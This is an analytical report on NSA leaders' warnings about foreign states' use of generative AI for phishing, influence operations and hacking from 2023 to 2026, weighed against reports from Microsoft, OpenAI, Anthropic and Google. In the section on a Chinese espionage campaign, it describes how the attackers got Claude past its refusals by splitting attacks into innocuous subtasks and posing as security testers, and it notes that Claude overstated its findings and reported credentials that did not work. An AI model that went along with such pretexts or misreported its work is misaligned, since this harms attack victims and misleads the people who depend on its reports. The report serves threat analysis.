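# NSA warnings about how China, Russia and other states use generative AI

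## The NSA's spokesmen and their first forecasts, 2023

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence for the United States from foreign communications and electronic signals, and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Since April 2023 its leaders have publicly warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use generative AI against the United States, or soon will. Generative AI produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example in 2023 was OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which gained more than a million users within a week of its launch in late 2022, according to the defence reporter Colin Demarest.

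The warnings concern hacking and influence operations. Much hacking begins with phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. An influence operation is a covert campaign by a state to shift opinion or behaviour in another country, for instance before an election. In 2023, NSA officials mostly made forecasts about AI in these two fields, and they offered little evidence that outsiders could check.

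### Two missions, one director

Timothy Haugh, the Air Force general who became NSA director in 2024, described the agency's two missions in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*, 2023). They are signals intelligence for the country's leaders and cybersecurity for "national security systems", the military's weapons and the companies that supply them. Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director in 2023, defined a national security system as any system that carries classified information or is used in war. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency covers civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. Joyce added that the NSA has broad authority to gather information but little to act on it, so it depends on partners such as the FBI, the Treasury and private companies.

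Another of those partners is US Cyber Command, created in 2010 to run military operations in computer networks. One officer leads both organisations, which Washington calls the "dual hat". In testimony that appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM Says They Should Keep*, Haugh defended the arrangement on the grounds that spies and military hackers work in overlapping areas. An attack on a foreign network can expose the route the NSA was using to spy on it. Someone has to decide whether the attack or the spying matters more, and Haugh argued in his written answers that the best person to decide is one who is responsible for both. A 2022 study led by Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also found substantial benefits in the arrangement.

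At Haugh's hearing on 12 July 2023, Senator Marco Rubio complained that his committee often struggles to oversee intelligence money and activity once they pass to Cyber Command (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2023). The dual hat also affects how to interpret the warnings. A director who speaks about foreign hackers has read the intelligence on them, so he is better informed than almost any outside commentator. He is also less disinterested, because he commands the force that Congress funds to fight them.

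The officials who matter most for the warnings are these:

| Official | Office | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gen. Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and commander of Cyber Command | May 2018 to February 2024 |
| Rob Joyce | Cybersecurity director of the NSA | to early 2024 |
| Gen. Timothy Haugh | Director of the NSA and commander of Cyber Command | February 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gen. Joshua Rudd | Director of the NSA and commander of Cyber Command | from March 2026 |
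| Tim Kosiba | Deputy director of the NSA | in office by September 2026 |

Joyce, a civilian, had been at the agency for 34 years by the spring of 2023 and had once served as White House cyber coordinator, according to *Former NSA cyber leader Joyce says automation is key to countering AI* (Mitchell, 2024). Nakasone joined OpenAI's board after he retired. Haugh was still deputy commander of Cyber Command when he testified in July 2023, and he spoke that summer as a nominee. The Senate confirmed him that December, according to the NSA's *Senate votes to confirm Lt. Gen. Timothy Haugh to lead CYBERCOM* (2023). President Trump removed him in April 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a permanent successor for almost a year. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) describes Rudd and Kosiba pushing a rapid overhaul of the agency.

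### Why a secretive agency began to talk

For decades the NSA said so little that people joked its initials stood for "no such agency". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentioned the joke when he interviewed Joyce in April 2023 and asked what had changed. According to the CSIS transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, Joyce first pointed out that private companies own and run most of the internet, so knowledge of a foreign hacker's tools does no good until it reaches them. Giving a company classified information rarely helps, because the employee who receives it may hold a clearance, but the colleagues who would have to act on it usually do not.

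The NSA learned to separate what it knows from how it knows it, which Joyce admitted it had never done before. "What we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it," he said. The agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which exchanges threat information with industry, went from working with one company to about 300 in a little over two years. The agency also signs public advisories with other government bodies. Haugh cited the recent advisories on Chinese hackers in US critical infrastructure as a model, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

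This works well for technical warnings. An advisory can conceal how the NSA learned of an intrusion and still describe the malware and internet addresses involved, which companies can then search for in their own records. In its 2023 AI forecasts, the NSA told the public what it expected without explaining how it had reached that view, and it gave companies nothing to search for.

The agency also wanted public support that year for renewing Section 702, the law that lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad who use American internet services. The law was due to expire at the end of 2023. When Lewis invited him to make the case for renewal, Joyce said the NSA could not do cybersecurity at its current scale without the law, but he did not use AI as an argument for it.

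### Joyce at CSIS, 11 April 2023

Lewis brought up ChatGPT and worried that it would write better phishing messages. Joyce agreed at once, then listed things the technology would not do.

Joyce said the model would not automate all attacks on organisations within the next year. This was the only forecast about hacking in the talk that had a date attached. It was also a very safe one, since it would hold as long as hackers somewhere still did some of the work themselves. He also said that nobody could give the model a piece of software and tell it to find all the zero-days, the flaws that the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed. He put this in the present tense, so he was probably judging the tools of that spring. Because he said "all", a model that found one or two such flaws would not have proved him wrong. He cited no tests. After he retired he became much more concerned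 about this, as Jessica Lyons reported from a later RSA Conference.

He made similar points that day at an event held by the security company CrowdStrike. According to Vumetric's *US cyber chiefs warn AI will help crooks, China develop nastier cyberattacks* (2023), he said he did not expect automated attacks to move through systems at unprecedented speed, at least in the near term. He expected AI to help defenders too.

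Joyce expected AI to speed up people who already knew their trade. It would "optimize the workflow" of malicious users and make them better or faster. It would not replace hackers in the near term, but hackers who used it would outperform those who did not. He gave no date for these forecasts and no figure for how much faster hackers would become. His later remarks about the NSA's own analysts make his reasoning clearer. He said language models "hallucinate", or produce false statements, which the agency cannot pass on to a president. But a model that picks out which items deserve attention can save an analyst hours even if it is right only 90 percent of the time, because a person looks at the results. Joyce himself compared this with hackers' use of AI, and in both cases he pictured an assistant with a human in charge.

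His most specific forecast was about language. He expected generative AI to give foreign hackers believable, native-sounding English for phishing emails, conversations with targets, and the back stories of false identities. He said it would also help with "malign influence", his term for influence operations. This was the best supported of his claims that day, because anyone with a ChatGPT account in April 2023 could check that it wrote fluent English. He was still predicting that foreign hackers would adopt it and that their victims would be fooled. Hallucination was not a major obstacle to phishing, because an email can be believable even if its contents are false.

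Good English might make little difference to skilled attackers. A few minutes earlier, Joyce had said that an attacker who did a little research and tried several times could get even him, the NSA's cybersecurity director, to click on a bad link. If he was right, skilled attackers were already getting through, and AI would mainly help hackers with poor English and those who wanted to send convincing messages in bulk.

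Joyce offered no intelligence to support these forecasts. His stated reason for them was that the technology was impressive and sophisticated, a view he shared with much of the public. He referred only to "malicious foreign actors" and named no country, though he had earlier listed Iran, North Korea, Russia and China as the "big four" of state hacking. He later spoke of China as a heavy investor in AI and a likely thief of American models. On the thefts, he said he could not discuss specific threats and argued from past cases in other industries. He also warned separately that the methods of China's elite units would spread through its very large force of less skilled hackers. Judging by his account of how AI helps hackers, it might well speed up that spread, but he did not make the connection.

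### "I won't say it's delivered yet"

Two weeks later Joyce spoke to a much larger audience at the RSA Conference, a yearly gathering of the security industry, held in San Francisco from 24 to 27 April (NSA, 2023). He called generative AI a "technological explosion" and a game-changer in the making, but would not say it was one yet, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. He again ruled out a "magical technical capability" that could break into everything.

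In the same talk, he said for the first time that hackers linked to states and criminal groups were just starting to experiment with ChatGPT in their work, and that the technology was already making phishing more effective. On 11 April he had only predicted these developments. This shift from prediction to observation is the most important change in what he said that month, but it has little support, because Cybersecurity Dive reports no country, hacking group or incident as evidence.

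Joyce was more specific about Russia in the same talk. He said Russia had carried out more than 2,000 attacks on Ukraine in 2022, including over 300 on the defence and security sectors and more than 500 on other government bodies. InformationWeek's *NSA Gives Assessment of Cyber Threats from Russia, China, and AI* reports these numbers and names particular Russian operations. Joyce could therefore give details in a public speech when he had details he could release. On AI, he either had very little detail or could not share it, and an outsider had no way to tell which.

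The remaining claims were forecasts. AI would shorten the attack cycle and the time intruders need inside a network. It would also help them rewrite malicious code to look new, making it harder to detect with the many defensive programs that recognise malware by known features. Within a year, Joyce said, there would be "a bunch of examples" of attackers successfully using AI as a weapon. This was a bolder forecast than any he had made at CSIS, because it set a deadline and could prove wrong. Fordham University's *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official* reports a talk from January 2024, by which time he was saying that attackers were using AI to improve the English in their phishing messages.

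Joyce told the RSA audience that the NSA was also watching for attempts to destroy trust in AI models by manipulating them, and that defenders could use AI to search huge volumes of computer logs. He called China the "pacing threat", the rival against which the United States measures itself. He named artificial intelligence as one of the fields in which China has ambitions, and told companies in those fields to expect Chinese intrusions. InformationWeek does not report him saying that Chinese hackers were using generative AI.

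### The 2024 election

Joyce said little about influence operations, but Haugh made them the main AI issue of the summer. On 20 July 2023 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the coming election cycle would be "slightly different" because of generative AI, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried under a headline about AI dangers. His wording was milder than the headline, and the report mentions no incident behind his forecast. Haugh knew the subject, having helped lead the joint NSA and Cyber Command effort against Russian interference in the 2018 midterm elections and run Cyber Command's side of the election work in 2020.

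Haugh's written answers from the same month are even more reserved. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked what AI would do to cyber threats and information warfare, and when. He replied that AI in cyberspace operations "could be a disruptive technology change", and gave no date. Asked to assess the AI of rival states, he wrote that China and Russia were pursuing it for military decision-making, weapons and autonomous vehicles. He was describing their existing programmes, and did not mention hacking or influence. In the hearing itself he added that China had concentrated its AI on controlling information and its own population, and might export the tools, as it had exported its internet censorship technology. The threat he described was to people whose governments buy Chinese surveillance systems, and had little to do with American voters.

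The strongest statement that July came from outside the NSA, from Michael Casey, the nominee to run the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. He told senators on 12 July that "we're already seeing" how AI can enhance malign influence, and that it could help hackers. He gave no example, and his phrase could mean either that officials had caught propagandists using AI or only that they could see how it might help them.

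Nakasone was more direct on 28 September 2023, when he spoke at the National Press Club in Washington and announced the NSA's new AI Security Center. Asked whether the United States had detected Russia or China trying to influence the 2024 presidential election, he said, "We haven't seen that yet," according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He did not say where the agency had looked. The question covered influence by any means, with or without AI, and the vote was still more than 13 months away. Nakasone pointed out that many other countries would hold elections first.

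## Reports of AI in phishing and election influence, January 2024 to August 2025

On 9 January 2024 Joyce told a conference at Fordham University in New York that attackers had begun using AI to write better English to their victims, in phishing emails and in more elaborate approaches, as he had forecast the previous spring. He said the NSA was also "starting to see" less capable people use AI to guide them through the technical side of a hack, according to Fordham University.

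Joyce named no country or group for either use. Judging by ITPro's *NSA* (2024), he was talking mostly about crime when he said that AI was helping to "turbocharge fraud and scams". He also said that attackers subscribed to all the well-known generative AI services, and that the agency was seeing "intelligence operators [and] criminals on those platforms". Intelligence operators work for governments, so he was claiming that foreign states used commercial AI, but he did not say which ones or what they used it for.

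That quotation comes from TechRadar's *AI is helping China-backed hackers but it's also helping to hunt them* (2024). The reporter also wrote that AI was helping Chinese groups get past firewalls, but none of the remarks quoted in the article supports this, and the reporter acknowledged that Joyce gave no example of a recent attack involving AI. When Joyce discussed Chinese hackers at Fordham, he said AI was helping to catch them.

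He also said that AI "isn't the super tool that can make someone who's incompetent actually capable", though it would make those who used it more effective and more dangerous. His second observation is harder to check than his first, because anyone who receives a phishing email can judge its English, but a hacker who has taken technical advice from a chatbot may leave no sign of it in the victim's network.

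### How AI helped to find Volt Typhoon

Joyce argued at Fordham that in the near term AI was "absolutely an advantage for the defense". His example was Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. US agencies had found the group inside American critical infrastructure and judged that it was preparing for sabotage.

These hackers exploited flaws to take over accounts or create new ones that looked authorised. They also logged in with stolen passwords and routed their traffic through hacked routers in the United States so it came from ordinary addresses, according to The Cipher Brief's *How AI Is Helping the U.S. Unravel China's Dangerous Hacking Operation*. Once inside, they used the network's own administration tools rather than traditional malware. Antivirus programs had nothing to flag because the hackers looked like employees with valid passwords.

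But the intruder did not behave like that employee. Machine learning software can learn from a network's records who usually logs in, at what hours, and to which machines. If an engineer's account suddenly connects at night to machines the engineer never uses, the software can flag it for a person to check, even though the password is correct. Joyce said the accounts stood out because they "don't behave like the normal business operators".

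Software for spotting unusual behaviour is a different technology from the chatbots that attackers were using, and security companies had sold it long before ChatGPT existed. Joyce was comparing a mature tool used by defenders with a new one used by attackers. He may well have been right about the balance in January 2024, but Volt Typhoon is weak evidence about which side gains more from generative AI.

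He qualified the example in mid-March, at a briefing for reporters about two weeks before he retired. He said AI was "one of the tools" for telling normal activity from abnormal. It had uncovered some of the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but the NSA had also relied on vulnerability scans, which check systems for known weaknesses, according to SC Media's *US's Volt Typhoon crackdown continues*. IT Brew's *NSA says US still finding victims of Volt Typhoon's espionage campaign* (2024) reports that the government was "still finding victims". The share that AI had found could not be calculated because the total number of victims was unknown.

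At the same briefing, Joyce warned against exaggerating what attackers were gaining from AI, saying "we're seeing more promise than impact at this point". He was referring to people who were still learning how the tools worked and testing their limits. Later that year, by then a former official, he told The Cipher Brief in *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024) that both the threats and the benefits were enormous.

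### Five state groups on OpenAI's services

On 14 February 2024, between Joyce's two appearances, Microsoft and OpenAI published evidence that outsiders could compare with his claims. Microsoft already tracked the servers and accounts of many state hacking groups. It shared this information with OpenAI, which searched for the same groups among its users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describe five of these groups, using Microsoft's code names. OpenAI closed the five groups' accounts.

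| Group | State | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; help with simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea and drafting likely phishing messages to them; questions about published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (assessed link to the Revolutionary Guards) | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways for malware to avoid detection |
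| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation and likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies; fixing code; ways to hide programs on a computer |

The Iranian group asked for phishing emails, including one made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Salmon Typhoon mostly used the model as a search engine. According to Microsoft, the model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that could have had a malicious purpose.

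These findings support Joyce's statement that intelligence operators were using the big commercial services, and they identify the countries he had left out. They also support what he said about phishing, since three of the five groups produced text probably meant for it. The companies saw the drafts but do not report how many emails the groups sent or whether anyone fell for them. The two reports provide no evidence on Joyce's other observation, that AI was guiding less capable hackers. All five groups worked for states or had links to them, and several had been breaking into networks for years before they used chatbots.

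OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what hackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. It based this judgment on earlier tests of GPT-4, its best model at the time, with outside security experts, and found that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with it. Nobody measured how much time the groups had saved. OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in finding that it helped hackers little. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and a major investor in the company, reported no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and no particularly novel techniques.

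Both companies could see only part of the activity. Microsoft tracked 160 state groups and presented these five as a sample. Its method could not detect groups that used unfamiliar accounts or ran freely downloadable models on their own computers. Still, the reports agree well with Joyce's description a month later, "more promise than impact." State hackers had quickly adopted AI for ordinary office work and some phishing, but nobody had shown that it gave them access they would not otherwise have had.

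### The 2024 election and Meliorator

Haugh, by now NSA director, had forecast that generative AI would make the election cycle "slightly different". In his March briefing, Joyce said he expected more automated calls like the one that had recently imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire. An American political consultant had commissioned that call, so it is weak evidence about foreign influence. Joyce said that Russia was "very motivated" to disrupt American support for Ukraine.

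The most detailed public case of 2024 was Russian. On 9 July the Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains. The operators had registered the accounts with email addresses at those domains. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led the development of the software behind the accounts. In 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up an organisation with access to the software, and the Kremlin approved this and helped to pay for it.

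The same day, the FBI issued a joint advisory about the software, called Meliorator, with the Cyber National Mission Force, two Dutch intelligence services, the Dutch police and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The NSA did not sign, but its director, Haugh, also led Cyber Command, which includes the Cyber National Mission Force.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how Meliorator created and ran fake accounts. An operator picked a type of person, and the software filled in a location, political views and a biography. It stored these false identities as "souls" and kept lists of actions for them to carry out, such as liking, sharing and commenting on posts, under "thoughts". It gave each account an IP address that matched its supposed location, and it could read and answer X's verification emails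 by itself. As of June 2024 it worked only on X, though its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

American officials presented this as an AI case. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, called it the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm "enhanced" by generative AI. The technical details suggest a smaller role for AI. It supplied profile photos for one type of bot, with the help of Faker, a free tool that programmers commonly use to fill test databases with invented people. The FBI judged that the most convincing type used no AI, because the operators built it from data they had collected from websites. Meliorator could also reply to direct messages, the task for which a good chatbot would have been most useful, but it generally did not, in order to limit the need to respond in real time.

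The posts were often clips of Vladimir Putin. In one, a fictitious Minneapolis resident shared a video in which Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces of the Second World War. The Justice Department did not say how many people saw such posts. X had suspended many of the accounts before the government acted.

Other evidence from that year points to a small effect. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations it had shut down had not gained a significantly larger audience through its services. In September, officials of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, told reporters that AI was speeding up foreign influence work but had not yet revolutionised it. They said Russia had produced more AI content about the election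 than any other country. The office judged how foreign states worked but never assessed how far they had changed anyone's mind, because its analysts would have had to search through Americans' social media posts, as Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) explains. Haugh's "slightly different" was about right as far as anyone could tell, but nobody in the government had measured the effect on people's opinions, which mattered most to voters.

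### Nakasone's change of view

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. That October, weeks before the election, he called AI deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people) and Chinese election meddling "nonissues".

Evidence of Chinese activity grew over the following months, much of it from OpenAI, on whose board he sat. In February 2025, the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently in China, who had generated anti-American articles in Spanish and worked on what looked like a surveillance operation. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that by June the company's investigators had found Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write social media comments, as well as performance reviews of that work for their bosses. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, described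 "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics".

In August 2025, Nakasone told reporters at the DEF CON hacker convention that propagandists could now work "at an efficiency, at a speed and a scale we've never seen before", comparing this with the foreign campaigns he had followed as an intelligence official. His example was GoLaxy, a Beijing company that an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reported that he called GoLaxy's methods the "next generation" of Chinese information operations and contrasted them with Russia's reliance on human propagandists.

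The evidence was 399 leaked pages. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, had received a link to them that April. He showed them to his colleague Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, who was at first "very skeptical", according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They made their case in a New York Times essay, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). By their account, GoLaxy collects social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals and uses generative AI to run false personas that adapt to each target. It had files on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

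Goldstein and Benson describe two GoLaxy campaigns. In Hong Kong, the company searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for participants in the dispute over the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to answer the law's critics. Before Taiwan's election of January 2024, it gathered political data and recommended using bot networks to exploit divisions between the parties. The recommendation does not prove that anyone used the networks, and the party GoLaxy wanted to undermine won the presidency.

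The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1 in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese vote and more than four years after the Hong Kong law, so neither campaign is evidence of what R1 added. Yet much of the alarm concerned GoLaxy's use of R1, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) linked personas made with it to both campaigns. GoLaxy may have used earlier models in Taiwan.

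Goldstein and Benson also acknowledge that the pages contain no examples of the personas' conversations, and that GoLaxy's active operations appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. The files on members of Congress are therefore evidence of interest in Americans, and perhaps of preparation, but not of a campaign against them. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or targeting US officials, although it deleted web pages about its government work when the Times asked for comment. Axios could not verify the documents in August because they were not yet public. Vanderbilt has since released them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

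Mareike Ohlberg, a specialist on Chinese propaganda, later compared the leak with procurement records and the websites of similar firms. She found that GoLaxy is one of many companies that sell opinion monitoring and paid commenting to the Chinese authorities, mostly for use at home. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the accounts researchers had identified from GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, and people ran most of the others with the help of software. But Ohlberg expects generative AI to help these firms abroad, because they are short of staff who write foreign languages well. Joyce made much the same argument about phishing in 2023.

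Nakasone's two statements can be reconciled. In 2024 he was playing down an immediate danger to an American election, and in 2025 he was describing a capability that a Chinese company seemed to be building and had tried out in Asia. But "we are seeing now" goes further than the leak, which contains plans and sales claims but very little about results. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters that AI can certainly strengthen influence operations but that "it remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

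Nakasone also no longer spoke for the NSA. He headed the Vanderbilt institute that was publicising the documents and sat on the board of an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek. He called on private companies to help find and counter such campaigns after the Trump administration had largely dismantled the government offices that tracked them.

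## Warnings about AI that carries out attacks, November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model, Claude, to do most of the work in a spying campaign, including much of the hacking. Claude worked as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. The state hackers whom Microsoft and OpenAI caught in 2024 had used chatbots only as assistants.

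### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign and closed the accounts it found. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

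The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers also pretended to work for security companies that were testing defences. Most of their tools were open-source programs that professional testers use.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get into a network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People still made the main decisions, including which targets to choose, when to move from looking around to breaking in, and what to steal. This roughly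 fitted what Joyce had pictured in 2023, an assistant with a human in charge, except that the human had far less to do.

Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Hallucination matters more here than in phishing because attackers can't get into a system with invented login details.

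Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names none of the victims and does not explain how it traced the group to the Chinese state. It also leaves out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and code samples, that let other companies search their own records for the same hackers. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about that omission. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

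Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and argues in the report that they need such tools. But it also admitted that hackers had fooled Claude, and it volunteered Claude's errors, which make the model look less capable.

### Joyce's verdict in March 2026

Two years after leaving the NSA, Joyce began a talk at the 2026 RSA Conference with the case, and The Register covered the talk on 23 March. According to the summary on his website, *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (Joyce, 2026), he thought that AI attacks were already happening and that the Chinese campaign had worked. He thought the machines' advantage lay more in scale and patience than in intelligence, since they can reread code without tiring until they find a flaw.

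In April 2023 he predicted that AI would not automate all attacks within a year, and he was right. The Anthropic case came more than two years later, so it does not contradict his prediction.

He had changed his mind more about zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. In 2024 he told The Cipher Brief that AI could not find them and was "just not there yet". In the second half of 2025 he told a Google security conference in Washington that AI had already outpaced humans at finding software flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In June 2025 the AI agent XBOW had reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

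Some people hope that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own software first. Joyce's answer was "we suck at patching". Google and other large companies can fix flaws quickly, but many organisations run old, unsupported software or have nobody who can install the fix. In March 2026 he still expected AI to produce more secure software in the long run, but he worried that in the meantime attackers could take up the technique faster than defenders could respond. He advised companies to use AI agents to attack their own systems, since someone else would do it anyway.

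The summary on his website is headlined "AI-Powered Attacks Are Already Here — And They're Winning". The first half is fair, but "winning" overstates the case he was discussing, in which the hackers got into only a handful of about 30 targets.

Joyce gave a similar warning that August with Dave Luber, another former NSA cybersecurity director, according to *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026). Neither man still spoke for the government.

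### Official warnings, June to August 2026

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described what the NSA had told him about Anthropic's Mythos model and classified systems. Experts doubted his second-hand account. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

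Mythos is an American model. Testing it can show what foreign hackers might do if they stole it or built something similar, but not whether they have done either.

Later that month an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to launch major cyberattacks were months away. Such attacks could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses, according to Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. The forecast concerned what models would be able to do, regardless of who used them. Its deadline is unusually short for an official forecast about AI, but its accuracy is still hard to judge because people can disagree about whether an attack is major or has overwhelmed a defence.

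Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke more directly about foreign states in August 2026 at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. "Our adversaries are investing resources in AI capabilities designed to penetrate our networks," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. He was describing current investment and its purpose, and as deputy director he could have read intelligence that supported the claim. He did not say that any of this AI had got into an American network.

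Kosiba also said that AI agents were already part of "the engagements we are in today", without saying which side was using them. He accused Chinese companies of giving Iran geospatial intelligence, such as satellite images and maps, to help it hit American bases. In the remarks that Breaking Defense quotes, he made this accusation without mentioning AI. The Washington Post had reported in April that Chinese firms were using AI to analyse openly available data and track US forces, and that American officials disagreed about how dangerous this was.

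### The "defender's window"

Nakasone was calmer, telling a security conference on 6 October 2026 that there was a "defender's window", in which defenders had the advantage because "our adversaries haven't caught up". He meant that they had not yet used AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure and the most sensitive organisations (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

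This is compatible with Kosiba's speech, since a state can invest heavily in AI for hacking before it gets much benefit. But Nakasone sat on the board of OpenAI, which stood to profit if companies bought AI for defence while the window lasted. He also said that when he took command in 2018, intruders needed hours to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the network, and that by 2025 the average was 29 minutes. The figures came from the security company CrowdStrike, and he did not say how much of the change was due to AI.

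Two days after his talk, the NSA joined the FBI and other agencies in an advisory about Chinese government-linked hackers who combine "automated and hands-on" tools. In its announcement, the NSA does not attribute the automation to AI, and hackers had programs that scan networks and guess passwords long before chatbots existed. The announcement concerns Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company whose staff and tools helped hackers steal data from governments, manufacturers, hospitals and others. It is good evidence of large-scale Chinese hacking, but it does not show whether China had caught up in AI.

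Artex, an open-source program in which AI agents test a network's defences by attacking it, is more relevant. The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers had been using it against real victims since at least August, in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. The attacks had been under way for at least a month when Nakasone spoke, and had reached the kinds of organisation he was worried about.

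Several companies linked such attacks to China. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that CrowdStrike and the Russian security company Kaspersky had described Chinese-linked hackers who used Artex and a similar program, CyberStrikeAI. Jones (2026) described another campaign, against American defence and semiconductor companies, in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*.

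In September, Google reported that one Chinese group was experimenting with an AI-assisted series of attack steps, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents. Suspected Chinese spies were among those trying out open-source programs, and Google had evidence that one Chinese-linked group was building its own system, probably for espionage.

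North Korean hackers were also using AI, though the published examples are closer to the office work and deception of 2024. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Google described Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. In late October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) had also reported that use was growing but differed greatly between groups.

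None of this required great skill. The open-source programs could find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something failed. Google's analysts wrote that the programs "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly described the activity of AI agents in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace.

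In one case Google reported, analysts found AI agents on an exposed server that compared popular web applications before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and wrote and launched an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen hackers automate the whole process, from finding the flaw to exploiting it, without a person involved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and may have had no connection to a state. Some notes on the server were in Russian, but Markovic reports no link to the Russian government, and Russian-speaking criminals are common.

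The system also depended on fixes that were already public, so it was not finding zero-days. In another report, Google described the first zero-day attack code it believed someone had developed with AI. Those hackers were also criminals, and Google may have stopped them before they could use the code on a large scale.

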